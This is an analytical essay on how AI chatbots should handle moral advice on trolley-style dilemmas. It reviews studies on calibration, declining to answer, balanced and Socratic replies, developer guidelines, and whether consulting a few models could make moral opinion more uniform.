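Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which they give a 70% chance of rain. Nobody can check a model's probabilities this way in the footbridge dilemma, because there is no established correct answer to compare them with. A model could still work out a probability from its degree of belief in each moral theory. If it assigns 40% to utilitarianism and 60% to a theory that forbids using a person as a means, the probability that pushing is right is 40%. If pulling the lever in the switch dilemma has a 50% chance of being right under the second theory, the overall probability that pulling it is right is 40% + ½ × 60% = 70%. However, the 40% and 60% are themselves moral judgments that nobody can check.

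Wide support for an answer is evidence that it is right only if people's judgments are reliable. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) imagine a society that glorifies youth, where most people mistakenly think it right to endanger the old to protect the young. Surveying more of its members would only make the mistake look better supported. Support also depends on who is asked: 51% of the website visitors in the 42-country survey accepted the push, but only 22% of philosophers did.

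Stability limits how confident a model can reasonably be. If it approves the push in 60 of 100 wordings of the same question, it is right in at most 60 of them. If its average stated confidence is 90%, it is overconfident whichever verdict is right. But 100 identical answers can all be wrong, so high stability doesn't justify high confidence.

Recent models still change their verdicts on some less familiar dilemmas, and a model answering one user normally has no record of what it told others. Its developer would have to measure in advance how often its verdicts change, or have it answer several rewordings of the dilemma before it replies.

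### Declining to answer

Krügel and colleagues argue that chatbots shouldn't give moral advice because they aren't moral agents, and that developers should design them to decline questions that require a moral stance.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, explain why a computer might not be a moral agent. They imagine Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds unknown creatures on a beach that look just like mussels. If the creatures spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be touched and change his mind. Lara and Deckers think a computer lacks the emotional sensitivity to respond this way. But ChatGPT, which was released after their paper, would presumably not treat a talking creature as ordinary food, so their argument now depends on whether moral judgment requires feeling.

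Even if chatbots aren't moral agents, that alone isn't a reason for them to stay silent. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, point out that books aren't moral agents either, yet they help people learn to think about ethics. A better reason to decline is that people follow advice that may be arbitrary. In the follow-up by Krügel and colleagues, advice without an argument influenced people's judgments as much as advice with one.

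Declining works only when the model recognises a dilemma, and declining only some moral questions could be worse than declining none. Suppose a chatbot declines nine moral questions but answers the tenth because it looks like a question about school budgets. A user who has come to expect the chatbot to decline moral questions may take the tenth answer as purely practical advice. Krügel and colleagues also note that users can find ways around a chatbot's rules.

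A model that recognised every moral question and declined to answer it would be little help to many of its users. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 758 people, most of them young, in which 54% used chatbots for personal advice, which often has a moral side. Defenders of declining can reply that a model need only withhold its verdict where reasonable people disagree, and can still explain the problem. But to follow that rule, the model has to judge which disagreements are reasonable, which already requires a moral stance.

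### Setting out both sides

Krügel and colleagues say a chatbot would ideally give arguments on both sides, along with a caveat. This suits the bridge dilemma because each side has a serious argument, and a reader who hears both can decide for herself without a verdict.

Balance can mislead when one side is much stronger. If a chatbot wrote one paragraph for framing an innocent man and an equally long one against it, a reader might conclude that the question was open. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* includes the complaint that being "vaguely both sidesist" is not good enough when the stakes are high, and suggests that models separate factual claims from value judgments instead. That would help the head teacher who is thinking of expelling one pupil to keep five others in school, because whether the expulsion would have that effect is a factual question. It helps less with the bridge dilemma, where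 the story stipulates all the facts.

Another remedy is for the model to report how people's opinions divide. Lara and Deckers suggest that an assistant could alert users when they stray far from common sense or the law, since pure theory can lead to "foolish and very implausible conclusions". But telling users what others think also influences them. In the Moscow experiment by Venerina and colleagues, people often agreed, at least aloud, with six actors who all gave the same answer. A model that reports a large majority against pushing may therefore influence users almost as much as one that advises against it.

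A caveat probably won't do much to stop a model's answer from influencing people's opinions. General warnings that an AI may be biased or mistaken have mostly failed to do so. A more useful caveat would specify what is uncertain, for example that people on both sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether saving more lives can justify using someone.

### Giving a verdict and admitting doubt

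Someone who has to decide may want a recommendation, and a model that leans one way is more honest if it says so than if it pretends to be neutral. In the footbridge dilemma, it could say that it leans against pushing, that 56% of philosophers agree and 22% would push, and that nobody can check which side is right. If its developer has found that its verdict changes with the wording, it could add that.

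Readers may remember the model's verdict but forget how uncertain it was. A precise figure such as "70% confident" might even make the advice seem more authoritative, because it sounds like a measurement. Separately stating the model's confidence, how many people agree with its answer and how stable that answer is would make the figure harder to misread, but readers can easily skip a long list of qualifications.

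No experiment found so far has varied how confidently a chatbot worded its advice on a sacrificial dilemma and then measured people's judgments. The closest is the Moscow experiment, which varied whether the AI gave reasons but not how sure it sounded. In Wolff's German study, cautiously worded advice still moved people towards the deontological option, but the study had no confidently worded version for comparison. Older research on advice-taking gives some reason to expect confident wording to make a difference, because people often treat confidence as a sign of expertise.

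Liew and colleagues come closest to the subject in their September 2026 survey, but they didn't vary or measure displays of confidence either. Citing earlier work, they list such displays among the conversational cues that make a model seem human. Their respondents read sample dilemmas about topics like abortion and consent, imagined asking a chatbot for advice, and rated chatbots on several scales, but didn't read any advice.

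Respondents who found chatbots more human-like also saw them as more autonomous, and those who saw them as more autonomous thought them better able to tell right from wrong. Both associations were weak (standardised coefficients of 0.145 and 0.277). Even if both were causal, making a chatbot seem one standard deviation more human-like would raise its perceived moral capability by only 0.04 standard deviations (0.145 × 0.277) through perceived autonomy. Perceived intelligence had a larger, direct association with perceived moral capability (0.198). A confident tone might therefore matter more if it makes a chatbot seem intelligent than if it makes it seem human-like, but the survey didn't test this.

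Liew and colleagues recommend "uncertainty markers" so that users don't mistake fluent language for moral competence. They also list expressing uncertainty as a topic for future research, so the recommendation is a sensible guess.

An experiment could test whether hedging weakens advice by giving people advice for or against the push, worded either confidently or tentatively, and comparing the advice effect D under the two wordings. Researchers would need about 700 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in D from 40 to 30 points. If they added a no-advice control group, they could also see whether hedging weakens advice for the push and advice against it equally.

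### Asking questions instead

Lara and Deckers want the machine to give no verdict. The user proposes an answer, the assistant asks Socratic questions that expose the answer's weaknesses, and the user makes the final decision. Lara later developed the idea into SocrAI, a conversational bot that relies on continuous questioning, in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*.

Suppose a user says she would push the stranger because five lives matter more than one. An assistant with the functions Lara and Deckers list could ask whether one body would stop a trolley and what she means by "matter more". It could ask whether the same principle would require her to frame an innocent man to save five hostages, and explain the main ethical theories. It could also warn her that she is too tired or hungry to think clearly. Once she had made a decision, it could advise her on how to carry it out.

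Simpler programs of this kind existed long before ChatGPT. One presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who had suffered severe burns and insisted on his right to stop treatment. Users watched interviews with him, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time, users had to say whether to respect his wish, and the program then showed them material that might change their minds.

The main argument for this approach is that people learn to reason by doing it. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that ready-made verdicts take away chances to develop moral reasoning. Lara and Deckers also object to an adviser that applies the user's own values, such as one that Catholic experts design for people who want to be good Catholics. The user doesn't have to understand how her values lead to the recommendation, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. Richter (2026),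 in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, adds that critical judgment needs the kind of resistance that good friends and teachers provide, which is missing from a flattering chatbot.

Volkman and Gabriels like the idea but think Lara and Deckers have made their Socrates too neutral, since the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose giving users several AI mentors with distinct views, such as a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, that argue with the user and with one another. They admit that this could make moral improvement harder, but reply that philosophers are supposed to make things harder. However, users might consult only the mentor they already agree with. Lara and Deckers could also reply that an adviser with a strong point of view brings back the influence they wanted to remove.

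But questions can influence people too. The persuasive chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment argued mostly by asking questions, and it changed people's ratings within five minutes. An assistant that asks only about the man on the bridge, and never about the five people on the track, pushes the user in one direction even though it gives no verdict. Lara and Deckers recognise this danger and say that designers would need algorithms to prevent bias towards particular values. That is difficult because designers first have to decide which questions are worth asking.

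A Socratic conversation also takes too long for someone who has to decide immediately. For someone thinking about the bridge case at home, the most defensible reply probably includes both arguments, an accurate account of how opinion divides, and a question or two. The model could add a tentative verdict if asked. It could answer the question about the judge much more firmly.

### What developers ask of their models

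OpenAI's Model Spec, like a similar document from Anthropic, describes how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists headings from an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view", "No topic is off limits" and a guideline on expressing uncertainty. These favour discussing contested questions over refusing them. In a March 2026 post on the Model Spec, OpenAI says it wants models to follow the document and users' applicable instructions, not their own view of what is right, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

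Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as an attempt to teach the chatbot how to think, not just what to do. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude should try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" instead of adopting a fixed ethical framework. Anthropic compares ethics to open problems in physics and mathematics.

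According to the extracts in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Claude should lean towards "providing balanced information" on political questions and generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions". Someone who asks whether to push the stranger has solicited an opinion, and the question isn't obviously political, so this rule doesn't settle how Claude should reply. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's hope that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude's conduct as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy".

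"Calibrated uncertainty" refers to the probability of being right, while acceptance across ethical traditions is closer to support. None of these passages mentions stability, although it is the only one of the three that a developer can measure without asking for anyone's moral opinion.

### Justification and legitimacy

Lawfare describes the reticence that Anthropic asks for on contested questions as "recognizably Rawlsian". The philosopher John Rawls looked for principles that citizens with different worldviews could all accept. Schuster and Kilov also start from Rawls, but argue that current training methods don't produce verdicts that people on both sides of a reasonable moral disagreement have good reason to accept.

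In their view, there are two kinds of reason to accept a decision you disagree with. The first, justification, is that you have grounds to think the source knows better than you, as when a surgeon contradicts you about an operation. The second, legitimacy, is that the decision came from a fair procedure, as when your candidate loses an election. A decision's legitimacy doesn't depend on whether it is correct.

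Schuster and Kilov explain the problem of justification by comparing moral judgment with face recognition. A system trained on enough clear photographs of Barack Obama may recognise him in a blurred one, but it may fail on a clear photograph of Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, if it has seen too few pictures of him. Researchers can tell when it fails because they know who is in the photographs. A model trained on easy moral cases might get the bridge dilemma right, as with the blurred Obama, or wrong, as with Rudd, but nobody can look up the right answer to check. High blind ratings, such as those that Meincke and colleagues collected, don't solve the problem, because the raters couldn't look it up either.

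Training on many people's opinions doesn't give a model legitimacy either. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare possible answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Schuster and Kilov object that this method treats disagreement between raters as noise, so the model learns the majority's view. The raters don't discuss a policy and vote on it, and they can't foresee what the model will learn from their choices.

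Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot, and they cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 proposed statements. Participants agreed on most statements but split into two groups on others, including whether AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, which is very nearly the question in the bridge dilemma. Schuster and Kilov argue that even a fair vote on such a principle wouldn't make the model's verdicts legitimate, because voters couldn't anticipate how training would turn the principle into answers to particular cases.

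Their argument concerns systems that affect people across a society, such as those that allocate organs or recommend prison sentences. A chatbot's advice is different because a user can ignore it, as they could a friend's, and a friend doesn't need public approval to give moral advice. The problem of legitimacy is therefore weaker for a chatbot, but it remains, because a developer's choices affect the advice that every user of its model receives, whereas a friend advises a few people who know her. And if users don't notice how far advice has moved them, being free to ignore it protects them less than it seems to.

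Anyone who adopts a chatbot's verdict because the chatbot gave it still needs a reason to think its verdicts on such cases are reliable, and nobody has one for the footbridge dilemma. A verdict with reasons is easier to defend, because the user can assess the reasons without having to trust the chatbot.

Schuster and Kilov propose a compromise modeled on unelected officials, whose decisions people often accept without having voted on them. Health officials can restrict smoking because they answer indirectly to elected bodies and can give reasons, such as the danger of second-hand smoke, that others can contest. AI systems could meet similar conditions, but Schuster and Kilov insist that the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision. A user can judge whether a model's reasons not to push are good, but she can't tell whether the model reached its verdict because of them or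 produced them to fit a verdict it would have given anyway.

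## Could advice from a few models make moral opinion more uniform?

A popular model can give moral advice to far more people than a friend can. If many people take their moral questions to a handful of models that lean the same way, moral opinion across a population could become less varied. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses the term "value homogenization" for the risk that models reinforce dominant values and marginalize others.

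The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. Many people consult few models. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, put the number of people using language models at over a billion a week. How many of them ask for moral advice is unknown, though 54% of the mostly young people surveyed by Liew and colleagues used chatbots for personal advice.
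2. The models lean the same way. This is largely true of the two famous trolley cases and less true of unfamiliar dilemmas.
3. Advice moves judgments. Randomized experiments support this, but the effects vary a great deal between dilemmas and countries.
4. The shifts persist. The best evidence covers two weeks and comes from chatbots that researchers had instructed to defend one moral theory.
5. Opinion across the population therefore narrows. This is an inference from the other four steps, and it can fail even if all four are true.

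### Random verdicts and steady ones

Inconsistent advice is bad for the person who receives it, but it doesn't push everyone in the same direction. Let p be the share of people who approve of a sacrifice before any advice, m the share who adopt whatever verdict they are given, and q the share of the model's verdicts that favour the sacrifice. Approval after the advice is

p′ = (1 − m)p + mq

If the model's verdicts are random, q is one half, and approval moves towards 50%, where opinion is most divided. If the model always favours the sacrifice, q is 1, and everyone who changes sides changes in the same direction. (The formula assumes that people accept both verdicts equally readily, which Wolff's German results give reason to doubt.)

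Pfeffer and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on the switch dilemma. When GPT-4o took a side, it recommended pulling the lever 57% of the time, while o1-mini always did. If half of a population approved of pulling the lever and 30% of people adopted the verdict they received, GPT-4o's advice would raise approval to 52% and o1-mini's to 65%, so the more consistent model would make opinion more uniform. Pfeffer and colleagues also suggest that a model may learn a moral leaning from what people write online and then reinforce that leaning through its advice to them.

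Schuster and Kilov describe the same trade-off for decisions that affect people directly. Whether a driver gets a ticket or a warning can depend on which police officer stops her, and a machine could remove that arbitrariness. But if every self-driving car protected its passengers by endangering pedestrians, pedestrians would systematically bear a risk that used to fall on people more or less at random.

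A developer who makes a model more consistent could also make its influence on public opinion more one-sided. But a model can be consistent without always giving the same verdict. For instance, it could reliably set out both sides of the bridge dilemma.

### When one-sided advice increases disagreement

A simple measure of disagreement is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. Either the first approves and the second doesn't, or the reverse, so the chance is

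2p(1 − p)

It ranges from zero when everyone agrees to 0.50 when opinion is evenly split. The table shows how it changes for some illustrative shifts in approval.

| Approval before advice | Approval after advice | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 22.5% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 22.5% | 63% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 22.5% | 90% | 0.35 | 0.18 |

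One-sided advice in either direction reduces disagreement when people start out evenly split. When only 22.5% approve of the sacrifice, advice against it also reduces disagreement, but advice that raises approval to 63% increases disagreement because a minority view has become common. The 22.5% is Ikeda's Japanese baseline for the push, and the 63% is the share of Americans who approved after ChatGPT advised it, so no single population has shifted from 22.5% to 63%.

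Disagreement is the same at 22.5% approval as at 77.5%, so advice in favour of the sacrifice would have to raise approval above 77.5% to make opinion more uniform than it was at the start. Repeated advice could eventually do that. If a fifth of the remaining opponents switched to approval each time they received advice, and nobody switched back, approval would reach 60% after three rounds, 80% after six and 92% after ten. Disagreement would rise from 0.35 to 0.48 after three rounds, then fall to 0.32 after six and 0.15 after ten. An observer who measured opinion only after three rounds would conclude that the model had made it more diverse.

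The result also depends on whose opinions are compared. For example, the majorities in two equally large countries, A and B, might hold opposite opinions at first, and half of the people in each country might then adopt whatever verdict a chatbot gives them.

| Invented example | Before advice | After steady advice for the sacrifice | After random advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in A | 20% | 60% | 35% |
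| Approval in B | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Disagreement within A | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Disagreement within B | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Disagreement between a person from A and a person from B | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Steady advice halves the gap between the countries, from 60 points to 30, but increases disagreement within country A. Random advice also halves the gap, because it dilutes whatever made the countries different, and it increases disagreement within both. Chatbots could therefore make moral opinion more uniform across cultures without making it more uniform within them.

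### Do models from different companies agree?

In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) put five classic dilemmas to models from eight companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to analyse the case and pressed it for a choice if it didn't make one.

| Dilemma | Choices of the eight models |
|---|---|
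| Switch | 7 pull the lever, 1 declines to choose |
| Bridge | 6 refuse to push, 1 pushes, 1 declines to choose |
| Stealing an unaffordable drug to save one's wife | 8 consider the theft justified |
| Leaving one of nine people out of a lifeboat | 4 leave the artist, 3 the grandmother, 1 a sailor |

Gemini was the model that pushed, on the grounds that the numbers are the same as in the switch case. Mistral's model declined both trolley cases. The lifeboat answers suggest that models agree less when they have to compare people's worth. Another run could change some of these counts.

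On the two trolley cases, most of these models recommend what most people already think, or take a side where people are evenly split. Such advice would reduce disagreement. If a fifth of people adopted the models' majority verdicts, disagreement would fall in both dilemmas, whichever baseline one uses:

| Baseline | Switch dilemma, models say pull | Bridge dilemma, models say don't push |
|---|---|---|
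| 42-country average (81% and 51% approve) | 0.31 to 0.26 | 0.50 to 0.48 |
| Ikeda's Japanese survey (50.5% and 22.5% approve) | 0.50 to 0.48 | 0.35 to 0.30 |

These are small changes, and a fifth is only a guess.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested models from six companies on 27 variants of the trolley problem from an online game in which people had cast millions of votes. Required to answer yes or no, all the models chose to pull the lever in the standard case, as did 73% of players. All of them also chose to pull it when doing so would kill the person holding the lever, although only 38% of players would sacrifice themselves. If unanimous advice to do so raised that 38%, players would be more divided than before, by the measure above, until the share reached 62%.

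The models were divided on other variants, such as the one where the person on the other track was the decider's own mother: six versions pulled the lever and nine didn't. Some of the 27 scenarios are hard to understand as Ding and colleagues print them, so the simple cases are more informative than the overall pattern. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), which used more than 600 trolley scenarios, also found that models' stated reasoning varied significantly.

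Models seem to agree more about which values matter. Neuman and colleagues asked their eight models to rank five kinds of moral concern, and all eight put care and fairness in the top two places and purity last. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found nearly the same pattern in a different set of models, which mostly chose options based on care and fairness and rarely chose those based on loyalty or sanctity. But the models' preferences changed with the format of the question, so models that rank values the same way may still reach different verdicts.

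The reasons models give are more alike than their verdicts would suggest. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) judge 500 short moral cases. Three people from a pool of five also judged each case. For some cases, the judges picked the principles behind their answer from a list of ten that included harm, justice and keeping promises.

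| | Between people | Between models |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 88% | 91% |
| Overlap of principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Overlap of principles, excuses for not doing a duty | 0.27 | 0.48 |

The overlap is the number of principles two judges both picked, divided by the number that either picked. If one picks harm and justice and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The models agreed on verdicts only slightly more often than the people did, but they gave much more similar reasons. People who learned their moral arguments from these models might still disagree about verdicts but use a narrower range of reasons. However, five people are too few to show much about how varied human reasons are. Machidon and colleagues also chose short, clear cases, and none of their five groups was specifically about sacrificial dilemmas.

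### Does using AI make people more alike?

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) makes the broadest case that models make opinion more uniform. It argues that they reduce variety in language, perspective and reasoning. A model learns to predict the next word, which favours common phrases and ideas over rare ones. People who use its text start to write and think in similar ways, and developers train later models on what those people write.

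The paper by Sourati and colleagues reviews other people's studies and contains no new data. The university's news article, Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, calls the version in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* an opinion paper. In one of those studies, Indians who wrote about topics such as food with a model's help produced essays more like those of Americans. In another, people had more ideas with ChatGPT's help, but the ideas were less varied. These findings concern writing and brainstorming. Sourati and colleagues say that the long-term effects of relying on models are still an open question.

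Whether models' answers count as unusually similar depends on what they are compared with. A paper on the "Artificial Hivemind" argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that it compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests. Any two replies about the bridge dilemma will mention a trolley and five people, so they will resemble each other more than they resemble a reply on another subject. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

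Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who had the model write much of the text than in the control group, which had no model. People who had access to the model but used it lightly or not at all wrote essays much like the control group's.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it. People with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Heavy users also said the essays were less in their own voice, so an essay's neutrality is weak evidence of what its author thinks.

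A second part of the study avoids this selection problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. The students' own revisions had changed the essays slightly and in different directions, while the models changed them more and all in a similar direction. The models sometimes altered an essay's conclusion when asked only to correct the grammar. This is good evidence that models make texts more alike, but it can't show an effect on the students' opinions because they never saw these revisions.

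Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that AI can make people sound more alike and more extreme. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote a version based on the person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the person could edit that version. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI.

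With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. They also seemed more similar to one another on 22 of 29 qualities. Writers who had sounded unsure in their own words gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had sounded sure gained about 3. The writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

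Models made essays more neutral in one study and opinions more extreme in the other. This is probably because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, whereas the heavy users in the American study were free to give it just the question. A model may strengthen a position it is given to defend and hedge when it has none. If so, the two sides of an AI-assisted debate about a dilemma could write in the same polished style and sound further apart than they are.

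In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an AI assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote without one. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports that in the study of biased writing help, participants' own views moved towards the side the researchers had chosen, which was left-wing on the death penalty and right-wing on fracking. Such a shift in average opinion can increase disagreement as well as reduce it, as the 22.5% example showed.

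No study found so far has measured the spread of a population's verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas before and after people consult chatbots. Researchers could randomly assign some communities to one model, others to a mix of models with different leanings, and others to none, then compare the spread of verdicts after several months.

### Mirrors, rivals and other people

Models that agree with their users would preserve differences of opinion that giving everyone the same verdict would erode. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and Xu (2026) had 83 people talk with a chatbot that opposed their views, reinforced them or stayed balanced. The opposing chatbot changed opinions more. People who mostly hear their own views repeated have little reason to converge, which counts against the homogenization argument. But Conlon and Schwardmann found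 that even a sycophantic chatbot can bring people's views closer together by mentioning points they had overlooked.

Competition between models with different leanings would also help to keep opinion varied. Lyu and colleagues instructed chatbots to defend opposing moral theories, and this moved their users' views apart. If half a country consulted each chatbot, its citizens might end up more divided. But the deontological chatbot also lowered people's utilitarian scores, by 0.75 standard deviations, while the utilitarian chatbot left deontological scores roughly unchanged. On this evidence, a deontological lean shared by all the leading models would narrow opinion more than a utilitarian one.

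People also discuss moral questions with one another, and AI can add to those discussions. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot contributed arguments to group discussions. Groups with a bot labelled as an AI moderator raised about 8% more distinct arguments than groups without one, although participants didn't find the discussions more open to different views. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports that when AI suggested messages to people who could switch between discussion groups, the groups could become less divided by opinion. How much a person used the suggestions was unrelated to the change in the gap between their views and those of the people around them.

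Developers could make the advice more varied. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that a prompting method increased the diversity of values in models' moral explanations by 13%. Without this method, the models matched people's judgments closely when people largely agreed, which is when there is the least diversity to lose.

### Would more agreement be bad?

Few people regret that opinion on slavery has become more uniform. If a model's moral advice were reliably better than its users' own judgment, convergence on it would be progress, and keeping opinion varied for its own sake would leave some people wrong. But there is no comparable way to test an answer to the bridge dilemma, whereas two dermatologists who disagree about a mole can settle the matter with a biopsy, as Schuster and Kilov point out.

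Convergence can make a group's judgment worse even if it improves each member's. In the earlier example, 101 people are each right 60% of the time, and their majority is right about 98% of the time if they judge independently. If they all adopt the verdicts of a model that is right 80% of the time, each person is right more often, but all 101 are wrong together in one case out of five, so the majority is right 80% of the time.

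The example assumes that people's independent judgments are better than chance. If most people are wrong in the same way, a better model would help. But a model trained on those same people's moral views is likely to repeat their mistake, and once everyone follows its advice, fewer people will point it out.
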